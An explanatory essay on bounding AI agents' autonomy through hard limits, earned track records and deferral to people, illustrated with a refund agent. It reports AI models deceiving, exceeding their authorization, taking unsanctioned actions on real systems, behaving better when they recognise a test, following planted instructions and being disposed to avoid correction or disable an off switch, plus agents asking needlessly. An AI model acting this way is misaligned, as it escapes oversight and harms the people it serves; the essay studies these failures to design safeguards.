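| Limit | What the refund agent may do | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up orders, reply to customers, request refunds | It has no tool for editing prices |
| Data | Read the orders of the customer it is serving | The database returns nothing else |
| Destinations | Pay the original card, write to the address on the order | The payment and email systems refuse any other |
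| Spending | $100 per refund, $200 per customer per month, $20,000 per day in total | The refund waits for an employee |
| Time | Ten minutes and 20 tool calls per case | The agent stops and an employee takes over |

The last column matters as much as the second. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, recommends budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and risk. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, pass the problem on or undo its work. In the *Three-Layer* design, the agent can also carry out the part of its plan that stays inside the domain. If a customer wants $150 back, for example, the refund agent could still gather the evidence and draft a reply while the payment waits. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action if no rule covers it or if the person who approves it can't be reached.

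IMDA describes an envelope of this kind for a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. The transfer limit is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those terms. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so an attacker who tricks it can't extract the actual data.

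An envelope can contain only measurable limits. A shop can limit an agent to refunds of up to $100, but not to refunds for honest customers, so it still needs some way to deal with a dishonest customer who asks for $90.

### Limits in software and limits in a prompt

The shop could write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, or it could make the payment system reject larger refunds. The two usually have the same result. But if the agent misreads the instruction, or a customer's message persuades it to ignore the limit, the payment system will still reject the refund because its limit doesn't depend on the agent.

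Current products offer both kinds of limit. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex has network access off by default, and Claude Code can restrict its connections to a list of approved hosts. Users can also write rules in a text file, which takes little effort but works only if the model follows them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites tests in which agents using GPT-4 followed instructions planted by an attacker about 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often under stronger attacks. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may resist better, but a shop shouldn't have to risk its money on that.

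The firmest limit is to leave a tool out. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) starts each agent with only the tools for its level, so the agent cannot call the others. Ghanem describes a company that took the same approach after one of its agents did damage it could not reverse, although the data was recovered from a system snapshot. The company separated test data from live data, improved how it restores earlier versions and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

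Software limits have weaknesses too. *Subjects, Not Authors* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents without direct internet access exploited unknown flaws in a system they were allowed to use and reached another company's servers. Fixed rules are also poor at recognising things that are hard to define, such as an abusive message, and IMDA accepts that a model may do this better. It generally advises using fixed limits where possible, and adding monitoring or human review where they are less reliable.

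### How organisations apply the idea

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil, describes two systems that the company allows to do less than they can. It first grades what a system can do, which sets an upper bound, then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable.

One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential steps. It is allowed to make repairs because staff can check its results against the original data and undo the changes. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It may only advise, because its conclusions are hard to verify and equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well. These cases apply the view clearly, but the decisive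 judgment about whether the risk is acceptable depends on ExxonMobil's internal questionnaires, so another company could use the same method and reach a different answer.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* publishes its scoring system, which rates an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, which can require outside validation and continuous monitoring. This rule is meant to keep many low scores from hiding one serious danger. For instance, a system that only gives advice reaches the top tier if it handles regulated medical or financial data.

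The shop's refund agent could fall in the middle or top tier, depending on who scores it. ARC's sample profile for agents that make payments totals 15 points, which puts it in the middle tier. Its profile for self-directed agents, which include customer service agents that resolve complaints alone, totals 28 and falls in the top tier. The refund agent fits both descriptions. The payment profile also gets the lowest score for authority to act, though the scoring guide reserves that score for agents that only read or advise and assigns a 3 to "full transaction execution authority". ARC acknowledges that scoring is subjective and captures only one moment. The tier also applies to the whole agent, so it can't separate a harmless lookup from a large refund.

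Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorts actions instead. According to IMDA, it scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

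Tomašev and colleagues would also vary how long a permission lasts. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work but receive access to critical systems only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that passes work to another should pass on only the access the work requires. If the refund agent asks a second agent to trace a parcel, the second agent needs the tracking number but not the payment tool. The paper proposes this design without testing it, though limiting access in this way is long-established security practice.

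### Stakes that nobody foresaw

All of these schemes require someone to judge the stakes before the agent acts, and that judgment can be wrong. Dayos counts password resets among its fully reversible actions. But if an agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't recover the files the impostor has already copied. The harm depends on who is asking, so it can't be judged from the type of request alone.

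The probability is uncertain too. If the shop has paid 1,000 large refunds without a harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, even the check that catches 13.6% would be worth $2.04, more than it costs.

One reply is to limit the loss instead of predicting it. If the payment system rejects anything above $100, the shop can lose at most $100 on one refund, however poor its estimate of p. Another is to respond to uncertainty with more scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that a system require more of its human reviewers in unfamiliar situations. A leaked address can cause harm that no payment cap limits, so the first reply is stronger for money than for information.

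### Harmless steps that add up

A fraudster who wants $5,000 can ask for 50 refunds of $100, each within the agent's limit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can split a job into pieces because the harmful intent may become visible only when someone puts them together.

Cumulative limits answer part of the objection. The $200 monthly cap would stop this customer after two refunds, and the daily cap would limit a fraudster with many accounts. For data, IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted material could move through the whole system. This would show, for example, that a customer's message can influence an email to somebody else. Software can also look for changes in a familiar action, and Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command the user has already allowed reappears with a suspicious addition. These defences work only for combinations that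 somebody thought to look for, so they don't fully solve the problem.

### Limits that widen under pressure

An envelope that starts narrow may widen over time. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to have a similar effect, since an agent that skips expensive checks can be faster and cheaper. The shop might raise its limit from $100 to $300 before Christmas, when the queue is longest, and never lower it. Good performance can justify widening an envelope, but a long queue isn't evidence that the agent is reliable.

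*HAIF* recommends that teams keep a register of what they have delegated, why, and how well it has gone, and that they treat taking work back from an agent as routine rather than an admission of failure. Ghanem would record who approved each increase in an agent's autonomy. Both measures make the drift visible, but a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds may still approve every increase. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip for speed on tasks such as financial transactions. Such a floor would have to bind the shop's competitors too, or the shop would lose customers by keeping to it.

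## The view that autonomy should be earned by a record of reliability

A shop could use its agent's past decisions to judge whether to raise the agent's refund limit. Under graduated trust, an agent starts under close supervision while its owner tracks how its decisions turn out. The owner gives it more freedom once its record reaches a threshold, and withdraws that freedom after failures. *Trust, Then Autonomy*, which sets out the company Sublime Security's approach, describes autonomy as something customers grant over time based on evidence, not something a vendor builds into a product.

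This view can work alongside limits that depend on the task. To decide whether a check is worthwhile, the shop needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and the agent's record is the obvious way to find out.

### Trainee doctors, driverless cars and security agents

Medical schools and hospitals already promote people this way. *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (Ten Cate, 2013) describes five levels of supervision for trainee doctors. A trainee has a separate level for each kind of work, so they may take patients' histories alone but still need a supervisor in the room to insert a chest tube. The last column applies the same idea to refunds.

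| Level | Trainee doctor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Practises on old complaints |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Pays after an employee approves |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor nearby, who comes if asked | Pays clear claims and passes doubtful ones to an employee on duty |
| 4 | Acts alone, with review from a distance or afterwards | Pays alone, and an employee audits a sample |
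| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Checks other agents' refunds |

Kennedy and colleagues (2008) found that when supervisors decide whether a trainee can work independently, they consider whether the trainee is truthful, conscientious and aware of their own limits, as well as how often the trainee succeeds. Truthfulness matters because a trainee who hides mistakes can have a clean record without being reliable.

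California licenses driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. The department can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's two driverless permits but let it continue testing with safety drivers.

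Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, applies graduated trust to AI agents that do security work. The matrix is a table in which each workflow has a row recording how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. At first, a person might approve each removal. The agent might then gain independence as its record improves, and lose it again after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

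Every grant of autonomy in the matrix also expires unless somebody renews it, whereas a grant with no expiry date would last until somebody objected. A manager who forgets about an agent therefore leaves it with too little autonomy instead of too much.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets each refund wrong with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets n refunds right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

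(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the shop therefore needs about 3,000 refunds without an error. At 400 refunds a day, that takes just over a week, and checking them takes 100 hours and costs $2,000. If the employee misses a quarter of wrong refunds, the shop needs 4,000. The shop must also count the refunds the agent proposed, not the ones it paid, or the employee's corrections will make the agent look better than it is.

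The shop's present agent, which gets 2% of refunds wrong, would make about 60 mistakes in 3,000. But a $40 refund doesn't require an error rate as low as one in 1,000. A 67-cent check that catches three in four errors costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 2.2%. Records build up fastest for small, frequent decisions, where the shop has the least to lose. For a $5,000 bulk-order refund, a $1 check that catches nine in ten errors remains worthwhile until the rate falls below one in 4,500. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 13,500 refunds without an error, or more than 18 years for a shop that handles two bulk orders a day.

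The shop doesn't have to restart the count after one mistake. It can accept one error in about 4,750 refunds, or two in 6,300, and be just as confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But it has to set the number of refunds before it starts. If it simply waits for 3,000 clean refunds in a row, an agent that errs once in 1,000 will eventually pass by luck, after an average of about 19,000 refunds, or seven weeks.

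The formula ignores everything the supervisor knew beforehand, so these figures may seem too pessimistic for surgeons, whom hospitals let operate alone after far fewer than 3,000 operations. People know a lot about how human skill carries over from one case to the next, and a surgeon who has done 50 operations well is unlikely to do something absurd in the 51st. People have much less experience of how agents fail, so an agent's owner has to rely more on the count.

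### Waymo's miles and the freeway ban

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American road crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, so they concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

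Comparing injury rates takes fewer miles than comparing death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles. A developer would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars do no worse than human drivers. A large fleet will have some injury crashes, but it will soon have enough of them for a useful comparison.

Waymo now has such a record. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than it would expect from human drivers. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,025. Chance could easily move a count of 185 by about 27 in either direction, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%.

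The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and RAND's test requires none. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. A single death over 271 million miles raises the upper bound on the death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human average. Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would be fair only if the human figure left them out too.

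Waymo produced the 82% figure itself, but independent evidence also suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. A regulator who relied on the average would overestimate how much safer the cars are in San Francisco.

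On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

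The ban is compatible with Waymo's good record. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of its miles probably came from slower roads, and very few can have involved a closed freeway. California also acted before anyone was injured, which makes sense because a mistake at freeway speed could kill several people. In effect, the state withdrew permission for one set of conditions and still accepted the record as evidence where it applied.

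### A new model has a new record

A shop's agent may be running on a different model a month after it earns more autonomy, unlike a promoted doctor, who is still the same person. Zeltser therefore counts a significant change of model or version as a reason to reconsider how much autonomy to grant.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the view that autonomy should be earned by a record of reliability. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to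 go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

Those are failures of truthfulness and of recognising limits, which medical supervisors assess separately from skill. The new model might have settled refunds more accurately than the old one and still have warranted less autonomy. If a shop had given its agent more autonomy because of GPT-6 Astra's record, and let its software switch models automatically, it would have depended entirely on OpenAI to notice the problem.

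Frequent releases also leave little time to build a record for each model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A shop with two bulk orders a day would receive about 120 in two months, and even 120 orders without an error would be compatible with an error rate of 2.5%.

But starting over with each version would throw away useful evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models in use up to that summer, relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that newer ones are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment. It also lists the argument's main weakness, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

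METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in Anthropic's Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

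Their reasoning applies to any attempt to carry a record forward from one model to its successor. If a model has caused no disaster because it isn't able to, its clean record is little evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. For example, if a refund agent has never emptied a shop's account because it couldn't work out how, a more capable version might still do so.

### Changed tasks, rare failures and tests

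Even if the model stays the same, the shop adds products and changes its returns policy, and fraudsters learn what the agent accepts. Amla's anecdote about an agent that became more generous after one glowing review suggests that the agent's own behaviour can drift too. The shop could count only the last 30 days, but having fewer refunds to judge by would weaken its conclusion. The 12,000 small refunds a month would still be enough, but 60 bulk orders would not.

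The total number of tasks can be misleading when failures are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic identified only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

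The rate of four failures in 481 million transcripts understates how often the models fail when they have the opportunity. A model without internet access could not have broken into anything, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of access. Likewise, if a refund agent has handled 10,000 claims, of which 12 were serious attempts at fraud, its record against fraud consists of 12 trials. Even if it passed them all, its true failure rate against fraud could still be over 20%.

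A model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another, because rates of misbehaviour can be very different when the model has the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this is not an estimate for everyday use.

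Good conduct in a test may not carry over to real use either. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. If a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching, graduated trust has a serious problem, because a record earned under supervision doesn't show how the agent will act without it.

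Records from actual use are valuable for this reason. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But a model can build that kind of record only after it is released.

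### Trial runs, staged release and demotion

Defenders of graduated trust can answer much of this by collecting evidence faster and more safely. In a trial run, for example, the new version handles real or past cases but can't act on its decisions. If the shop has 3,000 old bulk-order refunds on file, it can test a new model on all of them, plus every known fraud, overnight instead of waiting four years. However, old cases won't include new kinds of fraud, and a capable model may detect from the dates that no real money is at stake.

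Staged release limits the damage while the shop learns whether a new version is reliable. A version that misread the returns policy could cost the shop $4,000 a day if it handled every claim, but only about $200 a day if it started with 5% of them. Testing would be slow, however, because at that share the new version would need 150 days to handle 3,000 refunds. A sensible shop would start with a small share and increase it as the results come in.

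Precursors can stand in for rare disasters, as injury crashes partly do for deaths. The shop could count how often the agent requests a refund that the payment system blocks, or tries to open the wrong customer's record. California used this kind of evidence when it acted on the construction closure. But precursors are useful only if they have the same causes as the disaster, so an agent that never mistypes an amount may still believe a skilled liar.

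Rules for demotion deal with failures that get through anyway. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design in which evidence from past work can widen an agent's permissions only for future tasks and only after someone approves the change. If a specified security event occurs, the system removes permissions immediately, and the agent can regain them only in a newly authorised task. Amazon's *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also recommends automatically reducing an agent's autonomy after security events. Demoting quickly and promoting slowly is reasonable when an unnecessary demotion adds a few days of checking and a late one could do far more harm.

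The trigger for demotion has to suit the volume of work. Suppose Zeltser's phishing agent wrongly removes one message in 10,000, a rate its owner considers acceptable. If it removes 10,000 messages a quarter, it will make at least two mistakes in about one of every four quarters, and its owner will keep demoting it even though it performs as expected. If it removes 1,000 a quarter, this will happen in about one of every 200 quarters.

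Some failures are too damaging to learn from by letting them happen even once. If the agent could delete the only copy of the shop's customer database, 3,000 days without a deletion would still be compatible with a daily risk of one in 1,000, or about 31% over a year. The shop should keep a backup or withhold the tool that allows deletion, however good the agent's record is.

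## The view that the agent should judge when to ask

On this view, a good agent limits its own autonomy by acting when it is sure and deferring to a person when it isn't. Spending limits and track records cover whole classes of refunds, but some problems show up only in a single claim. For example, a customer might request a $40 refund with a photograph of a different kettle from the one on the order. The refund is within the limit and the agent's track record hasn't changed, so unless somebody wrote a rule about photographs, only the agent can notice that the claim needs a person.

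### A confidence threshold

The simplest way to decide when to defer is a confidence threshold, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive from costs. The agent makes a decision, estimates the probability that it is right, and asks a person if the estimate is too low. If a question costs c and a wrong action costs L, the cheapest threshold is

1 − c/L

Asking an employee costs the shop about 67 cents in staff time, so the agent should ask about a $40 refund when it is less than 98.3% sure, and about a $12 refund when it is less than 94.4% sure. These thresholds hold if the employee is always right. If the employee catches only three in four errors, they fall to 97.8% and 92.6%. The calculation applies the earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost to one refund at a time.

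The method depends on calibration, the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. An agent that is 99% confident about claims it gets right only 90% of the time would pay all of them without asking, which would save 67 cents per $40 claim but lose an average of $4.

### Learning to defer to a particular expert

A threshold doesn't account for who will answer the question. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes learning to defer, in which a system learns to make predictions and, at the same time, to decide which cases to hand to an outside expert. It needs training cases that show where the expert does better than the model. The system might then keep a doubtful claim because the employee would do no better, and hand over a fairly clear one because the employee almost never gets that kind wrong.

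Most of these systems assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) makes the deferral rule depend on the expert's recent results, since people get tired. This method outperformed earlier ones on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. A refund agent that used it could send fewer claims to an employee who had started to approve everything by late afternoon. But the agent would have to know which of the employee's recent answers were wrong, and a shop may take weeks to find out.

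Experts also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models them as a queue and points out that the system also learns from each answer how accurate the model is at a given confidence level. A new agent therefore has a reason to ask more often than it will need to later.

### KnowNo asks when several options remain

KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, replaced the model's raw confidence with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. It works as follows:

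1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software discards every option below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect 400 example situations, label the right option in each, and record the probability the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sets the cut-off so that the right option meets it in 341 of the 400 examples. If new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the right option will meet the cut-off at least 85% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off so that it can reuse the same set of examples.

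Suppose the refund agent's cut-off is 0.3. If it scores a refund at 0.55 and a replacement at 0.35, both exceed the cut-off, so it asks an employee. If it scores the refund at 0.9, it pays the refund without asking.

The guarantee can require a lot of questions. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target of 75%, its plans were right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked. But it needed help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A weaker model can meet the target by asking more. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 kept the plans' success rate at 87% but raised the share of cases that needed help from 67% to 86%.

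The 85% is an average, so the robot could do much worse on hard cases and better on easy ones. The guarantee also assumes the person answers faithfully. If an employee always clicks the first option, the method still produces the right list of options, but the shop pays the wrong refunds.

### Successors for language-model agents

Later systems apply conformal methods to longer tasks and to software. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets a robot's threshold for asking based on whether whole tasks succeed, because one doubtful step can spoil the steps after it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) lets a language model hold back answers to maths problems. The model released 88% of its answers to the easiest problems and only 6% of those to the hardest. It is right to hold back more answers on harder problems, but this leaves nearly all of the hardest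 ones for someone else to solve.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives agents that operate phones a separate model that scores the risk of each proposed tap or message. Conformal calibration turns the user's limit on harmful actions into a cut-off, and another model decides whether to stop a risky action, reconsider it or ask the user to confirm. CORA made far better decisions about when to intervene than the phone agent AutoGLM did alone. But its rate of harmful actions on dangerous tasks was slightly higher, at 4.37% against 3.58%, so a statistical limit on harm doesn't ensure less harm than an agent would cause without it.

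Two benchmarks tested whether ordinary models ask at the right time without such methods. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person, but they often discovered the gaps only after starting work. Models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks when given full information and 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. The scoring was harsh because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that finds 61% of gaps, the best rate in the test, would find all four in a typical task only about one time in seven.

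*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models' judgments about when an agent should act with the majority view of three computer science students. Many of the 156 scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

| Test | Failed to ask or stop | Asked or stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | Missed 39–86% of gaps | 45–64% of questions were irrelevant |
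| Trinh and colleagues, programming tasks | Missed 64–77% of gaps | 44–74% of questions were irrelevant |
| Pochampally | Acted in 20–59% of cases where the students would not | Held back in 19–29% of cases where the students would act |
| CORA | 4.37% harm rate on dangerous tasks | 19.23% needless interventions on dangerous tasks, 0.42% on harmless ones |

Deferral can be worthwhile even with error rates like these. Suppose the refund agent asks about 61% of its wrong refunds and about 20% of its correct ones. Out of 400 refunds a day, eight of them wrong, it would ask about 83. An employee who catches three in four errors would spend two hours and 47 minutes checking those 83, and staff time and losses would total about $229. Checking every refund costs $347 and checking none costs $320. But the agent would still pay three wrong refunds a day with high confidence, and those might be the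 ones that a fraudster had worked on.

An unsure agent doesn't always need to ask a person. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small controller to choose between asking the user, looking something up, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. To get training data, they copied the software environment at each decision, tried every permitted option and recorded the results. The gains were small, at most 0.0575 on the benchmark's overall score, and the agents used small models. Still, the idea suits a shop, where the agent can often settle a doubt by checking the order again.

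### Why an agent would accept a veto

These methods determine when an agent should ask, but they don't give it a reason to accept the answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure whether the action would.

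Take an action that is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −50 with a probability of 0.1. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who stops 13.6% of bad actions | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 | 4.68 |

Waiting for the perfect judge gains 5, because the veto removes the bad outcome and leaves the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action will turn out well or badly. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human would use it only when the robot would choose to stop if it knew what the human knows.

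With the poor judge, waiting gains only 0.68, even if the judge never blocks a good action. If the judge blocks more than about 7.6% of good actions, the robot serves the human better by acting without permission. The paper accepts that a robot should sometimes do so. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the robot thinks the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10%, it values the perfect judge's veto at 0.5 instead of 5. It would then refuse to give up 1 to ask a question worth 5. The paper therefore warns designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

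Part of the original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says these assumptions are usually unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Whether the robot waits still depends on what it believes about the action and the human.

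### Overconfident agents that exceed their authority

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to escalate, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. A business that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could see its agent ask far fewer questions with the same instructions. These are small or older models, so the exact figures probably don't describe the best current ones.

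Knowing that an action needs permission is a separate skill from knowing whether an answer is right. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authorization into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

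Across 6,864 runs with four recent models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. More reasoning made almost no difference. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%). Looking at the results wouldn't have revealed the problem, because agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

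The 19.2% figure comes from tasks based on known failures, run in test software designed to leave the forbidden action available, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. It does show that agents often fail to stop when they reach the limit of their authority.

Asking the user seems to reduce overstepping but not prevent it. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may not be the cause of the difference, since agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to see. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, which a tired employee might not do.

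In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents, which often asked for help but not when they most needed it. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents readily requested detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously, but still rated them below Mirsky's Level 3 because the agents had a poor sense of their own limits. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that someone wanted kept secret, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone, where a sensible assistant would have asked first. The study was exploratory and doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgment.

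### An agent that does not want to be corrected

A harder objection is that deferral works only if the agent's goals give it a reason to accept correction. In the off-switch game, the robot gains whatever the human gains. Suppose that training has given a refund agent the goal of closing cases, so that every payment is worth +10 to it whether or not the claim is genuine. Paying at once is then worth 10, while waiting for an employee who judges perfectly and approves nine claims in ten is worth 9 on average. The agent can only lose by asking, and better calibration would only help it identify which claims to keep from the employee.

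Ordinary training could produce a mild version of this. Trinh and colleagues point out that current methods reward completed tasks and answers that people prefer, but don't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. OpenAI complained that GPT-6.1 Astra would go beyond a request without checking back. One would expect this from an agent trained that way, though it could have other causes.

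Good intentions don't fully solve the problem. In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to wait shrinks to zero as it becomes certain about what the human wants, even if it is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model, the human's veto is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

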